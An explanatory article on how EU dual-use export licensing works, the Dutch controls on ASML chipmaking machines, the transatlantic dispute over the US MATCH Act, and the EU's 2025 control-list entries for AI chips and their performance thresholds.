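# EU dual-use export control officials and the debate over EU-level controls on AI chips

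## Who decides what sensitive technology may leave the EU?

Dual-use items are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A milling machine that cuts turbine blades for airliners can also cut them for fighter jets, and a chip that trains a language model can also run a weapons simulation. Many governments therefore require companies to get permission, called an export licence, before selling such items abroad. In the European Union, the same rules apply in all 27 member states under Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation, which entered into force on 9 September 2021. National authorities issue the licences, so a German company applies to a German office and a Dutch company to the Dutch government.

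This split between common rules and national decisions mostly concerned specialists until the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and pressed its allies to do the same. Officials in Brussels and the national capitals now disagree about how much each government should decide alone. The easiest way to see who holds which power today is to follow one sale through the system.

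### One sale to China, step by step

Suppose a company near Stuttgart wants to sell a five-axis milling machine to a factory in Suzhou. Such a sale would be ordinary. Materials processing, the category that includes machine tools, accounted for 5,592 individual authorisations in 2022, more than any other category, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025).

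The company first has to classify the machine by comparing its specifications with the EU control list, Annex I of the Regulation. The list has more than 1,800 items in ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. Precise machine tools fall under entry 2B001. The 2 stands for materials processing, the B for equipment, and the last three digits usually show which international group first agreed on the control. Numbers in the 500s instead mark items that member states agreed to control although the international groups had not adopted them. If the machine is less accurate than the entry's threshold, the company can normally ship it without asking for permission.

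Suppose it is accurate enough to need a licence. EU general export authorisations give standing permission for exports to some friendly destinations. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the broadest one covers Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and a handful of other countries. It does not cover China, so the company needs either an individual licence, for one end-user, or a global licence, which can cover several items, countries and customers. Both last for up to two years. To get a global licence, the company must also show that it has an internal compliance programme.

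The company applies to the authority of the country where it has its seat, here the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA). It must give complete information on the buyer, the destination and what the buyer will do with the machine. BAFA's officers then weigh Germany's international commitments, any sanctions in force, and German foreign and security policy. They also assess how likely the machine is to end up somewhere other than the factory named in the paperwork. Much of this is judgement, and the Regulation does not prevent two competent authorities from reaching different answers about the same buyer.

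Before BAFA approves the sale, it has to check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical one. National authorities record their refusals in a secure database that the Commission runs. If Italy turned down a similar machine for the same factory last year, BAFA must consult the Italian authorities first. It can still grant the licence, but then it has to explain the decision to the other member states and the Commission. Another member state, such as France, may also ask Germany to refuse the licence because it believes the sale could harm its own essential security interests. Germany must consult France but need not comply.

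Another member state can block the export only if the goods are on its territory when the company applies. If the machine is in Austria, for example, BAFA must consult the Austrian authorities and refuse the licence if they object.

BAFA decides whether to grant the licence. If it refuses, the refusal is recorded in the database, where other authorities can see it. If it grants the licence, the company presents it to customs, which may be in another member state because the licence is valid throughout the EU customs territory. Some authorities use an electronic licensing system built by the Commission. Since December 2022 that system has been linked to national customs systems, so customs officers can check the licence directly. The exporter keeps its records for five years.

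The Commission runs the database and receives notice of refusals. At no point in the sequence does it approve or reject the sale.

### Four ways an item can come to need a licence

The milling machine needed a licence because it was on the EU control list. Under Article 3 of the Regulation, every member state must require a licence for every item on the list. This is the simplest route to a licence requirement.

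Article 4, the catch-all control, covers unlisted items that may be intended for one of three uses: chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or the missiles to deliver them; military use in a country under an arms embargo; or parts for military goods previously exported from the EU without permission. An exporter needs a licence if the authority tells it that the item may serve one of these purposes. An exporter that already knows of such a purpose must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence.

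An exporter who only suspects a prohibited use has a legal duty in some member states but not in others. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) lists fifteen states that have extended the catch-all to exporters with "grounds for suspecting" such a use, including Finland, Italy and Sweden. In Belgium, the rule applies in Flanders and Wallonia but not in Brussels. The other eleven states, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, have not adopted it.

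It is open to argument whether the military part of the catch-all covers China, which matters for any unlisted chip bound for a Chinese military laboratory. The Regulation defines an arms embargo by the kind of legal act that imposes it, such as a decision or common position of the Council, the body in which national ministers meet. But the EU's embargo on China goes back to a political declaration of 1989.

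Article 9 lets a member state control additional items on its own for reasons of public security or human rights. It must notify the Commission, which publishes the national control lists in one compilation. The first compilation, in October 2023, had Spanish and Dutch entries, and French entries followed in September 2024. By 2025 the compilation covered quantum technology, 3D printing and chipmaking equipment, according to the slides *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*. The Netherlands relies on Article 9 to control machines from ASML, which makes the world's most advanced equipment for printing chip patterns.

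Article 10 lets a member state require licences for items on another member state's national list. If the Netherlands has listed an item and the Commission has published the entry, for example, Germany can require a licence for that item without writing a list of its own. Bromley, Brockmann and Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute call such controls "transmissible" in their chapter *Developments in the European Union's dual-use and arms trade controls*. The word may overstate the article's effect, because a German exporter of an item on the Dutch list needs a licence only after BAFA has told it that the item may go to a use that threatens public security or human rights.

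### How the EU control list changes

The EU copies most of its control list, Annex I, from lists of sensitive items drawn up by four international groups. Three of them deal with weapons of mass destruction and their delivery: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (chemical and biological materials) and the Missile Technology Control Regime. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and a broad range of dual-use technology, including chips and machine tools. About forty states take part in it, including Russia. Its decisions need consensus, so a single participant can keep a new item off the list indefinitely. The decisions have no legal force until each government puts them into domestic law.

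Once a group has agreed, the Commission amends Annex I through a delegated regulation, which it adopts under a power that Parliament and the Council have given it in advance. Either of them can stop the regulation by objecting within two months, a period they can extend by another two. If neither objects, the new list becomes law in every member state without a national vote. A single government cannot block an entry, because the Council needs a qualified majority to object.

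The 2022 update shows how long the process can take even when nobody seems to have contested the changes. It incorporated decisions the international groups had made up to December 2021, including new entries on electronics, semiconductors and computers. On 14 July 2022, national experts met in Brussels to review the draft, with observers from the European Parliament, and BAFA staff presented the main changes. The Commission adopted the text on 21 October and published it on 11 January 2023, more than a year after the latest decisions it contained.

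The procedure is quick by the standards of EU legislation, but it gives the Commission only narrow power. Under the Regulation, the Commission must amend the list in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the international groups or by treaty, and it has no general right to add other items it considers dangerous. According to Bromley and colleagues, two questions divided the institutions when they negotiated the present Regulation. One was whether the list should stay tied to the international groups or also include items that the EU chooses for itself. The other was how much of the system's day-to-day running should move to EU level. On both, the Commission and Parliament wanted to go further than the member states would accept. Proposals to standardise licence processing times and the penalties for breaking the rules were dropped from the text.

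### The officials in Brussels

Within the Commission, the Directorate-General for Trade and Economic Security (DG TRADE) handles dual-use export controls, and Maroš Šefčovič is the responsible Commissioner. Ditte Juul Jørgensen is the department's Director-General. She was due to take over from Sabine Weyand on 1 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU institution announces five new senior appointments*.

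Below her, Peter Sandler heads the directorate for economic security, which includes export control. *Peter Sandler*, a profile on the website of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, dates his arrival at the then-new directorate to summer 2025 and describes teams that also handle investment screening and trade sanctions. The export control staff formed a "sector", the Commission's term for a team inside a larger unit. Stéphane Chardon was its head, according to the programme of the European Commission's *Export Control Forum 2025* (2025), a public conference held that November. Denis Redonnet, a Deputy Director-General and the Commission's Chief Trade Enforcement Officer, closed the event. These titles may have changed since, because the European Commission's *Trade and Economic Security* page carries an organisation chart dated 4 June 2026, three days after the change in leadership.

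Chardon's team and its superiors prepare the delegated regulations, write guidelines, run the shared database and compile the annual report. They can use any of these to influence a national licensing officer, but they cannot instruct one.

### The Dual-Use Coordination Group

Officials from the Commission and the member states meet in the Dual-Use Coordination Group, which the Commission chairs. Each member state sends one representative. The group examines any question the chair or a member raises about how the Regulation works in practice, and it can consult exporters and others outside the group.

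Its work is mostly technical. In 2022 it met six times in ordinary or special session and held one public forum with industry and civil society. The European Commission reports that the group discussed how a "national measure" differs from a "national control list" under Article 9, licences for large projects, and exports of knowledge or files rather than physical goods. The group also reviews old refusals to decide which should stay in the database. During 2022 it finished reviewing those from 2013 and made progress on those from 2014, a backlog that suggests its resources are limited.

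Expert groups under the Dual-Use Coordination Group handle much of the detailed work. One deals with surveillance technology and spent several years on guidelines for exporters, which the Commission published in October 2024. Another, on emerging technologies, exchanges risk assessments and took up quantum technology in 2022. Three more cover enforcement, licensing data and the training of officials. The emerging-technology group is the natural place for national experts to share information about AI chips, but it has no powers beyond that.

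The Coordination Group cannot bind a member state. It has no vote on individual licences and cannot order a government to adopt or drop a control. Its influence comes from regular meetings, through which officials get to know each other and hear early what their neighbours are planning. A state that grants a licence another has refused can expect questions. This influence is useful, but it depends on every government being willing to listen.

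### The officials who sign the licences

National offices make the binding decisions, and their place in government varies by country. Germany's BAFA is an agency under the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy. France's Service des biens à double usage (SBDU), led by Mathieu Fossat in November 2025, is part of the economy and finance ministry. Dutch companies apply to the Central Import and Export Office, a branch of Dutch customs that acts for the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but the ministry handles sensitive cases itself. Finland's licensing authority is its Ministry for Foreign Affairs. Belgium leaves licensing to its regions, so the EU has more licensing authorities than member states.

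Officials in an economy ministry hear daily from exporters, while those in a foreign ministry hear from diplomats. This probably affects their decisions, but the public statistics are not detailed enough to test this.

### What the licensing figures cover

Those statistics have improved. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026), published on 25 June as the Commission was starting to evaluate the whole Regulation, gives figures for 2024. Member states authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion, about 3% of everything the EU sold to the rest of the world, and refused 487 transactions. China was the largest destination with 25%, ahead of the United States with 21%. The United Kingdom and South Korea had 7% each, and Ukraine had 3%.

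Compared with the 2022 figures in the European Commission's earlier report, the value of authorised exports had risen by about a third, from €57.3 billion, and refusals had fallen by 40%, from 813. These totals do not show whether officials had become more lenient, because they do not separate changes in what companies asked for from changes in how authorities answered. Companies that expect a refusal may never apply.

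China's quarter share covers only individual and general authorisations, so it doesn't show that member states approved €19.4 billion of sensitive exports to China out of the €77.6 billion total. The shares by destination leave out global licences, which often cover several countries at once and carry estimated or open-ended values. In 2022 global licences made up 48% of all authorised value, and the published totals don't show how much of that was for China.

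The figures are weaker still for chips. Member states report their licences under 52 broad "types of items", each of which can combine several entries on the control list, and even a single entry covers different kinds of goods. Entry 3A001, for example, covers radiation-hardened circuits for satellites, fast signal converters and microwave components. An AI chip inside a finished server may be listed under computers instead. The total value of licences is even less useful for tracking chips, because other goods dominate it. Nuclear materials, facilities and equipment alone made up 41% of the value of individual authorisations in 2022.

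These statistics cover only licences, which exporters may use in full, in part or never. They omit exports of chips that fall below the control list's thresholds and that no authority has subjected to control in another way, because those chips need no licence.

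## How did the Netherlands come to control ASML's machines, and how has the EU answered US pressure?

ASML, based in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Finer patterns put more transistors on a chip and cut the power each one uses, so making competitive AI processors requires very good lithography. The finest patterns come from extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells and which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer wavelengths, 193 nanometres in the most advanced models. A factory with only DUV machines can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times, though this is slower and spoils more of the output. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made a Huawei phone processor this way in 2023. Since then, the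 argument over export controls on ASML's machines has mostly been about DUV.

ASML assembles its machines in the Netherlands, but US export rules also apply to some foreign goods. One rule covers goods whose American content exceeds a set share of their value, normally 25% for exports to China. The US government can lower that share to zero for particular equipment. Another, the foreign direct product rule, covers goods made abroad with certain American technology or software. ASML builds light sources in San Diego, so both rules can affect its exports. A machine shipped from the Netherlands to China may therefore need permission from the Dutch government, the US government or both.

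### From an expired licence to a national list

EUV machines are on the EU control list, so ASML needs a Dutch licence to send one to China. The Dutch government granted one for a Chinese customer in 2018. The licence expired in 2019 and, after a US campaign against the sale, the government did not renew it. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

The Netherlands needed a new rule to control DUV machines, and it acted alone, under Article 9. On 30 June 2023 the government announced a ministerial order on advanced chipmaking equipment, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, which took effect on 1 September. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, an exporter must apply to Dutch customs for a licence to send the listed equipment anywhere outside the EU. Moving it to another member state requires no licence. Another law firm, Bird & Bird, noted in *Dutch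 national additional export control measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* that the order's item codes did not appear in the EU control list.

The order names no target country, but it was widely understood to be aimed at China. Tuoi Tre News' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment* (2025) attributes the Dutch licence requirements to US pressure to limit shipments to China. The order covered ASML's TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion machines, the most capable type of DUV equipment. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for two of these models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of customers in China.

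The Netherlands next extended its controls to two older machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Reinette Klever, then the minister for foreign trade, announced the change on 6 September 2024, and it took effect the following day. She acted "for reasons of security", according to the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). The government stressed that the measure was not an export ban and that officials would assess each application separately.

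The September decision had a limited practical effect on ASML. The United States already required a licence to send these two models to some Chinese factories, because in late 2023 it had cut the permitted share of American content to zero. After the Dutch announcement, ASML said it would apply for licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one. Techzine's *Netherlands further tightens export restrictions on chip equipment* describes the decision as bringing Dutch restrictions into line with US ones.

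The third measure covered metrology and inspection equipment, which factories use to measure patterns and find defects. Klever announced it on 15 January 2025, and it took effect on 1 April. It covered "only a very limited number of technologies and goods", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025). These included optical and electron-beam systems designed to find defects of 21 nanometres or less, according to the trade journalist van Gerven's *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list* (2025). Leading factories now look for defects below 10 nanometres, so the rule also covers equipment some way behind the frontier. ASML said it expected no effect on its business.

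This measure also followed an American one, announced in December 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* interprets the Dutch rule as a way to ensure that ASML applies for licences in The Hague rather than Washington. That seems right, and it explains why the Dutch government has repeatedly adopted rules close to the US ones even though it resents US pressure. By matching them, Dutch officials keep the power to decide individual cases, and can approve a sale that American officials would refuse. The published licensing figures are not detailed enough to show how often they have approved such sales.

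In May 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union still listed the 2023 order as the basis of the Dutch controls and recorded no further Dutch step on chipmaking equipment. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 36% in 2024. The controls are only part of the reason for the decline. Chinese chipmakers also bought heavily in 2023 and 2024, partly because they feared that tighter rules were coming.

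### Which other member states control chipmaking equipment

In May 2026, the EU published one of that year's two notices on national controls, which sets out Germany's entries in full. Germany requires a licence to export certain dry etching machines, which remove material from a wafer with gases or plasma. One type, used in making the newest kind of transistor, removes silicon germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon. Germany also controls scanning electron microscopes that can image a finished chip precisely enough to recover its design, equipment for testing wafers at temperatures near absolute zero, and the know-how for making the newest transistors. The entries, none of which covers lithography, apply to exports outside the EU, except to a short list of friendly countries.

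France has an order, last amended in March 2025, on equipment for producing, testing and inspecting advanced electronic components. Lithuania bans the export of all chipmaking machines through its road crossings with non-EU countries.

The barrister Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, summarises the second notice, published in July, which contains lists from the Netherlands, Spain and Finland. The Dutch list covers equipment for lithography, deposition (adding thin layers of material), etching and metrology, with the related software and technology. Spain's includes equipment for making and inspecting semiconductors. For Spain, the May notice shows only ammonium nitrate, anti-drone radio equipment and surveillance systems. The July text is probably the better guide, because it is later and compiles the lists themselves. Spain adopted its national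 list on 31 May 2023, about three weeks before the Netherlands adopted its own, according to the University of Liège's *First EU autonomous controls on the export of dual-use items*.

Some items that began on national lists, including most of Finland's, have since moved to the EU control list.

Other member states could have used Article 10 to follow the Dutch list, but there is no public sign that any has. The May notice has no section on Article 10. Authorities apply the article by notifying individual exporters, so its use would be hard to see from outside. Whether other states follow the list makes little difference for new ASML machines, which ASML exports under Dutch rules, but it could matter for used ones, which chipmakers in those states sometimes sell.

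### What the MATCH Act would require

So far the Dutch government has negotiated each step with Washington and then adopted it as Dutch law. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. If the Netherlands or Japan missed that deadline, the United States would restrict their companies' equipment itself, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *美国想限制阿斯麦对华出口，欧盟不干了* (2026). Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, writes that ASML would have to follow the same restrictions as its American competitors under threat of US sanctions. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, also mentions limits on companies' access to the US market as a penalty.

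Servicing may matter as much as new sales. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban on servicing would gradually reduce what Chinese factories can make with machines they already own. An earlier version of the bill contained such a ban. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators have since replaced it with a requirement that ASML get US permission to service restricted machines in China. That is still a large change, because American officials could end the work by refusing permission or not answering.

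Estimates of the damage to ASML vary. Reiners expects the Act to amount to a ban on selling new machines to China. JPMorgan, according to 葉, expects it to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. If China still accounted for a fifth of sales by then, that would be about half of ASML's Chinese business. The bank may be assuming that ASML could keep selling its less advanced machines, or that it would find other buyers. Reiners also points out that the White House could decide how strictly to apply the law, and that Donald Trump has tried to stay on good terms with Xi Jinping. A later administration could enforce it in full without asking Congress again.

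As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. Its supporters want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That same month, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow 2026) described a move to add three export control measures aimed at China.

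According to Reiners, the MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass until revelations in November that Nvidia chips were being smuggled to China through Singapore. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. The leaders still have to publish the final defence bill, both chambers have to vote on it, and the president has to sign it. Supporters hope to finish the votes before the Christmas recess.

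### The case for the bill, and the Dutch reply

Senator Pete Ricketts, who leads the effort in the Senate, argues that China will build its own chip industry unless the United States and its allies keep advanced equipment out of the country. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also backs the bill because she sees little point in refusing China the chips while selling it the machines to make them. Another argument for the bill is commercial, since American toolmakers already face tighter restrictions than some foreign rivals and lose sales while China still gets the equipment.

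The most detailed evidence of a gap between allies' export controls comes from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House of Representatives' select committee on China. The committee found that Chinese companies bought $38 billion of chipmaking equipment from five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. The purchases were legal, and the committee blamed some of them on differences between the three countries' rules.

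The Dutch government mostly argues that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls. It lobbied on this point in Washington in June and repeated it several times in the last week of November. Foreign minister Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that his government did not want unilateral decisions that apply outside US territory. The next day Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, Klever's successor in the trade post, told parliament that the bill went far beyond what was reasonable between allies. Prime minister Rob Jetten then said he would raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

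The German optics company Zeiss, which supplies ASML, warned that the bill would place a disproportionate burden on European companies. Reiners worries more about Chinese retaliation. When China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American measures, European companies suffered too, and he thinks China might punish the Netherlands as an example to others. He also argues that European governments do not share Washington's interest in holding back Chinese AI, since Chinese models give European users an alternative to closed American ones. The EU officially plays down this difference in aims. According to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026), it told the United States that it shared the American goal but objected to the coercion.

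### The ministers' meeting of 30 November

EU trade ministers met in Brussels on 30 November 2026, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined them by video in the afternoon (Council of the EU, *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, citing Politico, reported in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position. Ireland's minister, Helen McEntee, said she shared the Dutch concerns. Michał Baranowski, a Polish deputy minister, took a softer line and asked both sides to coordinate more and threaten each other less.

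Germany's support is probably the most useful to the Dutch. ASML depends on two German suppliers, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, so Germany also has jobs to protect.

Maroš Šefčovič, the trade Commissioner, said after the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He said the EU and its member states had effective controls and no leakage, and offered closer coordination with the United States "on an equal footing". He and several ministers had raised their concerns directly with Greer, who agreed to keep talking but stressed that the bill came from Congress. A senior European official told reporters much the same about the White House, 葉 writes. The bill did come from Congress, but the president can veto a bill or ask his party to change it.

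Sjoerdsma said that the ministers agreed on the principle of a joint European response if one became necessary, but that it was too early to decide what it would be. Nicolas Forissier, the French trade minister, had told Bloomberg a week earlier that every EU policy tool was available, but in Brussels he said that France would not rush while Congress was still debating. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) nevertheless describes Brussels as preparing for a trade confrontation. A 2023 EU law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, allows the EU to answer economic pressure with tariffs or limits on access to its market.

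The Dutch government defends its right to decide on export licences alone, but for protection it relies on trade retaliation, which only the EU can carry out. The Commission would lead the response if the US tried to take decisions on ASML licences away from the Dutch government, even though the Commission has no say in those decisions.

### Is there really no leakage?

Xinhua's account of Šefčovič's remarks includes no evidence for the claim, and whether it is true depends on what counts as leakage.

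He is probably right if it means new machines reaching China without a required licence. An advanced lithography machine is about the size of a bus, travels in many crates and needs ASML's engineers to install it, so the company would usually know if one reached an unauthorised factory. The smuggling that revived the MATCH Act involved Nvidia chips, which are small and easy to resell, so it is very weak evidence about Dutch export controls.

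Parts and know-how are harder to track. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine, partly with components from older ASML machines bought second-hand. The prototype had not yet produced working chips. The report does not show that anyone broke Dutch export law, but it is hard to reconcile with an absolute claim that nothing leaks.

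The American complaint, however, is largely about sales that allied governments allow. The select committee's $38 billion figure covers lawful trade, so it is not evidence that European officials fail to enforce their rules. It is also a total for all five suppliers, including American companies, and does not measure how much was sold through gaps between national rules. It does support the narrower claim that China could still buy a great deal of advanced equipment legally, which Šefčovič's answer does not address. Whether such sales should stop is a question of where to set the threshold, and the EU and the bill's sponsors disagree about that.

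The Dutch controls may also leave a gap inside the EU. If a chipmaker in Dresden wanted to sell China a used machine that is on the Dutch list but not the EU one, the Dutch order would not apply, because the export would be from Germany, and Germany's own list has no lithography entries. German officials could still require a licence under Article 10, or restrict the individual sale under their foreign trade law, but only if they learned of it first. The Dutch government can require a licence for a transfer to another member state in individual cases, but this helps only if it suspects the final destination before the machine leaves the Netherlands. No public evidence shows that anyone has used this gap, and adding the machine to the EU control list would close it.

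## Are AI chips controlled at EU level?

Yes. Since 15 November 2025, the EU control list has included the most powerful AI chips and the computers that contain them, so a company needs a licence to export them from any member state. Adding the chips took an unusual legal step, because the list normally follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block any new entry.

### How the EU got round Russia's veto

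Russia has vetoed additions to the Wassenaar list since 2022, according to the law firm Akin's briefing *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025). The group has still made some decisions. The Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force* (2025) counts Wassenaar decisions from 2024 among the changes in the 2025 EU update. But the update also dealt with risks on which, as the University of Liège (2025) notes, the international groups could not reach unanimity.

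The Commission can add items to the EU control list only if member states have committed internationally to control them, so the member states made a joint commitment of their own. On 23 May 2025 they told the Commission that they had all agreed to control further items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). The Commission consulted the Dual-Use Coordination Group on 12 June, according to its explanatory memorandum, and adopted the new list on 8 September.

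The reference to Wassenaar membership matters legally because the governments made the commitment as members of the group, but the group itself never adopted it. A company refused a licence might argue in court that the commitment is not the kind the Regulation means.

The method also seems to require every EU government's agreement in advance. A government that had refused to join the commitment in May 2025 could probably have kept the new items off the list, so getting around Russia's veto has in effect given each member state a veto.

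The new entries have numbers in the 500s. Their sub-entries continue from where the matching Wassenaar ones stop, presumably so that the items can move to the Wassenaar list if the group ever adopts them. Besides AI chips, the first batch covers quantum computers, some metal 3D printers and a good deal of chipmaking equipment. That equipment includes DUV lithography machines that can align one printed layer with the next to within 1.5 nanometres, which probably leaves only older ASML models in the resale gap between Dutch and EU controls.

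A second batch followed a year later. According to the register entry for the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026), national officials discussed it in a Council working party on 27 January and 21 April 2026, with a revised draft in between. It took effect on 20 November as Delegated Regulation 2026/2288. The 500 series now looks like a regular part of the annual update.

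The title of an article by the Dutch industry body Holland High Tech, *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, overstates the change. The EU now has more say over what needs an export licence, but it does not decide who gets one.

### Which chips and computers need a licence

Under the 2025 text, entry 3A501.a.16 covers any integrated circuit with at least one digital processing unit and a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. Entry 4A507 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one such chip.

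TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets usually count the multiplication and the addition separately, so an exporter can normally multiply the data sheet's speed by the bit length, which is the length of the longest number being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds their scores together, and uses the highest score if the chip can work at several bit lengths.

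Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is below the EU threshold. Its successor, the H100, performs about 989 trillion and has a TPP of about 15,800, far above the threshold. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for the H100, but the higher figure assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. The EU entry uses the lower figure.

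An apparent mistake in the EU text complicates the A100's status. A technical note says that a chip can reach the threshold of 6,000 with 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits, but the second example comes to only 4,800. The correct figure is 375 trillion. The US threshold is 4,800, so the drafters probably adapted an American example and forgot to change one of the numbers. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which is between the mistaken figure and the correct one. The threshold and formula should prevail over an example, and the A100 would then be uncontrolled, but a cautious exporter would ask its national authority.

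Neither entry exempts particular uses or customers, or chips designed for gaming, and the best gaming cards are now fast enough to be covered. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations a second for its RTX 5090, a figure that assumes the chip can skip some zeros in the calculation. Halving it to remove that speed-up, then multiplying by four for the number of bits, gives a TPP of about 6,700, so a shop would need a licence to export one under the 2025 text.

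Entry 4A507 has no minimum quantity, so it covers even a server with a single H100. It does not cover A100s, however many there are. The entry also applies to used goods, so a data centre that replaces its H100s cannot freely sell the old ones outside the EU.

An older entry, 4A003, may still cover some large machines built from slower chips. It is based on how fast a computer handles numbers of 64 bits or more, which matters for scientific simulations such as those used in weapons research. AI models mostly use much shorter numbers. AI chips needed their own entry because a processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero under the older measure, however good it is at AI.

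A company also needs a licence to export software specially designed to develop or produce a computer covered by 4A507, or the technology required to develop, produce or use one. Information already in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt.

The 2026 update changed the chip controls again. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a company that sells export software, reports that the Commission expanded the list of integrated circuits under 3A501. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) also mentions new electronic assemblies for advanced computing. The Commission described the added chips as having one or more digital processing units, but those words were already in the 2025 entry, so it is unclear from the description whether the change was to the threshold, the types of chip covered or only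 the drafting. Exporters should check the classifications above against the legal text of 2026/2288.

### Finland acted first

Finland has controlled AI chips since September 2024, more than a year before the EU did. The control, entry 3A901.c, is in the annex to a national law, available in Edilex's *Kansallinen valvontaluettelo* (2024). The entry lists graphics processors and several other types of chip as examples and sets the TPP threshold at 6,000. A separate entry covers computers that contain these chips.

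The Finnish entry is narrower than the EU one in one respect, because it covers only chips that can also exchange data with other chips at a combined rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Fast links matter because training a large model requires many chips to work together. But the condition leaves out some powerful chips, probably including the H800, which Nvidia made for China by slowing the H100's links without changing its 16-bit computing speed. The 2025 EU entry covers the H800.

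The Finnish entry also covers analogue processors, which represent numbers as continuous signals, while the EU entry covers only digital processing units. Few analogue chips come near the threshold today, so this difference matters mainly for future designs.

Finland also defines bit length differently, as the length of the longest input or output of an operation. An A100 can multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32-bit form, so a literal reading of this definition might double its score to 9,984 and put it above the threshold. The annex's worked example multiplies the speed by 16 for a 16-bit chip. By that method, the A100 stays at 4,992 and needs no licence, which is probably the intended result.

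Because the two entries differ, Finland kept its own entry when the EU control took effect. The Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs told exporters to use the EU entry number if both entries apply and the Finnish number if only the national entry does. Lester reports that Finland's list was still among the national lists the Commission published in July 2026.

On 5 November 2026 the Finnish government sent parliament a bill to remove overlaps with the Dual-Use Regulation and make export controls more effective, according to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Export Control News* (2026). The announcement does not mention the chip entry. Deleting the part on digital chips would change little in practice, since the EU entry covers most of the same products, but deleting the part on analogue chips would end a control that the 2025 EU list does not replace.

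### What an EU control adds to the American one

Most chips above the EU threshold are American designs, and US re-export rules still apply to them in Europe. The US Bureau of Industry and Security tightened those rules in October 2023 through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The US controls have a threshold of 4,800, so they cover the A100 as well as the H100. A German reseller therefore already needed US permission to send either chip to China.

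The EU control still helps, mainly with enforcement. A German company does not break German law merely by ignoring an American rule. German customs officers, unlike American officials, can open a container in Hamburg, and they can now check the goods against a specific entry on the EU control list. Without that entry, they would have to rely on the catch-all control.

The EU control would also still apply if the US changed its policy. In December 2025 Donald Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell its H200, which computes as fast as the H100, to approved customers in China. An exporter sending H200s there from the EU would need a European licence as well as American approval. It is unclear whether a European authority would refuse a sale that the US had approved, and there is no public record of one doing so. The latest licensing figures are for 2024, before the control took effect, and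 those for 2025 will cover only about six weeks of it.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

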